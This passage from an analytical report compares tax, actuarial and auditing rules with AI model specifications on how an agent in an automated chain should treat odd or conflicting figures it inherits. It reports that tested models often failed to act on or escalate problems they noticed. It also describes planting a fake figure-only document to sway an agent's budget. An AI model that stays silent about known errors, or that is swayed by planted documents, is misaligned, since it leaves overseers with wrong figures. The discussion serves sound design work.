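An expert's contribution, however large, doesn't reduce the auditor's responsibility for the opinion. A clean audit report normally doesn't mention the expert, because readers might then think the two share responsibility. The actuarial standard, however, requires actuaries to disclose their reliance on others. A chain of AI agents probably needs both one party answerable for the result and a record of where each figure came from.

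The table compares these rules with those for AI models:

| | When to inquire | Changing the figure | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular 230 | When information appears incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent | Gives no power to do so | Known errors in filed papers, to the client |
| Actuarial Standard 23 | When a questionable value could matter | Allowed by judgment, if disclosed | Reliance, adjustments and unresolved doubts |
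| Auditing Standard 620 | Always | The expert does more work, or the auditor tests further | Doubts about the work go back to the expert |
| Claude's constitution | No fixed trigger | Not beyond what the user wants | Other problems Claude notices |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | When something is unclear, sensitive or costly | Not by substituting the model's judgment | Assumptions and disagreements |

### A figure that looks odd but possible

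Suppose the engineer's estimate of 4.0 million includes 0.3 million for steel, about half of what similar repairs have needed. Nothing else in the file is relevant to the steel figure, and she may have found that most of the old steel can stay.

If the budgeting agent were a tax adviser, it would have to decide whether an unusual figure "appears" incorrect. Circular 230 doesn't define how unusual a figure must be to appear incorrect. An adviser could reasonably accept the figure, since rare things happen and the engineer was there, or ask about it.

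The actuarial standard gives a clearer result. The figure is questionable and could matter, because doubling it would raise the estimate to 4.3 million, above the council's limit. The agent should consider asking the engineer and, if it gets no answer, should disclose the doubt. It could also adjust the figure openly, but the new figure might be no more accurate if the only reason for the change is that similar repairs used more. An auditor would have to examine the engineer's assumptions anyway and would probably learn why the amount was so low.

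Under Claude's constitution, the agent would most naturally mention the steel and pass on 4.0 million. Under the Model Spec, it should state its assumption or ask, particularly if the council is about to commit money. Under Google DeepMind's proposal, it would challenge the estimate or request verification before vouching for it. All these responses leave the decision with somebody who can find out more, but none of the AI documents sets a threshold for speaking up. Mowshowitz similarly complains that many examples in the new Model Spec have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

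### A figure that contradicts another document

Suppose the engineer estimates the repair at 4.0 million in her message but at 4.6 million in her signed inspection report, which is in the same folder. Neither document is dated.

All three professional rules now require some action. The tax adviser must inquire because the figure is inconsistent with an important fact. The actuary has found a significant inconsistency and can get a corrected figure by sending the engineer one message. The auditor must resolve the conflict because the general auditing standard on evidence, No. 500, requires changed or additional procedures when two sources disagree.

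Cornelißen describes a similar case in the Model Spec, in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. That case is easier, because changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud and the payment may be irreversible. Instead of asking first, the budgeting agent could send a draft that uses 4.0 million and includes a note about the other figure. Claude's constitution has no example about conflicting documents, but its advice about other bugs would also have the agent include that note. Under the DeepMind proposal, an agent that can't reconcile the two figures has no basis for vouching for either.

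The contradiction shows that at least one figure is out of date or wrong, but not which. The report may be more careful, or the message may contain a later and better estimate. A signature isn't enough to decide between them, and averaging the two to 4.3 million would produce a figure the engineer never gave. If the report itemised the costs and they added up to 4.0 million, the agent would have found an arithmetic error. Even then, the actuarial standard is the only standard that clearly lets the receiver correct the figure. Ali's evidence gate would also allow the correction once a program confirmed the sum.

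### Where the rules agree and where they are silent

None of these rules supports changing an estimate without saying so. Under all of them, relying on someone else's work doesn't excuse a receiver for keeping quiet about a problem it notices. In philosophers' terms, the rules are closer to deference by default with exceptions than to strict pre-emption, because the receiver has to keep using its own knowledge.

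The rules are much less useful to a receiver that has found no problem with a figure but has its own estimate. The best weight for the agent's independent guess of 5.0 million may be 0.2, but a tax adviser who moved every client's figure a fifth of the way towards a guess would soon be in trouble. Only the actuarial standard allows something similar, partly because many of the figures that tax advisers and auditors handle are records, and blending a record with a guess makes no sense.

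The rules also don't specify what an agent should send if the deadline arrives before it gets an answer. An actuary can proceed with a disclosure and a tax adviser can refuse to sign, but an AI agent in the middle of an automatic chain may be unable to refuse without stopping the whole chain. Apart from the DeepMind proposal, the rules barely cover a third or fourth receiver, who may never see the first one's note.

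### Why a professional rule may not suit an agent

There is a reasonable case for applying these rules to AI agents. Language models learned from human writing, where phrases such as "reasonable inquiries" are common, and Askell and colleagues justify their preference for judgment by comparing Claude with experienced senior professionals, who don't need rigid checklists. An agent that followed Circular 230 well would avoid most of the failures in this report's experiments on inherited answers.

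A vague rule works for professionals partly because training, colleagues and past disciplinary cases give them a shared understanding of what it means. Models may not share such an understanding, as Bhan and colleagues found when they told several to flag only obviously bad forecasts. A duty triggered by what "appears" incorrect could almost never apply for one model and apply unmanageably often for another.

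Professional rules also rely on people to act on the problems they notice. The models that Pradhan and Goley tested often didn't, and neither of Ali's reviewers ever escalated. A professional who behaved like that could lose a licence. The Treasury can fine tax advisers or bar them from practice, so advisers have a personal reason to ask awkward questions. An AI agent has no licence, so the penalty has to fall on the company that built or deployed it, which needs logs to know what happened.

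A tax adviser can telephone the client, but the report-writing agent may know nothing about the engineer except the figure it received. A rule requiring inquiry is useless unless the chain's designer gives the agent someone to ask. An agent that handles thousands of figures could also send more questions than anyone has time to answer.

An agent should probably face a stricter rule on checking data than a professional does. Advisers and actuaries may accept data without checking everything, partly because their time is expensive. An agent can compare every figure in a folder with every other document for very little money, so it has less reason to wait until something looks wrong. That comparison would turn up the 4.6 million in the inspection report even if 4.0 million had not seemed suspicious.

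Comparing more documents also exposes the agent to more false ones. Someone who wants a higher budget could add a fake report to the folder, and the ban on obeying instructions in untrusted material wouldn't help, because the report would contain only a figure, not an instruction. This is a good reason for the agent to ask about a contradiction instead of correcting the estimate automatically.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow written rules. Such rules can still change behaviour considerably, as the evidence rule that Mao and colleagues tested did. But that rule was more specific than most of the guidance in either company's document, because it named the evidence the agent needed.
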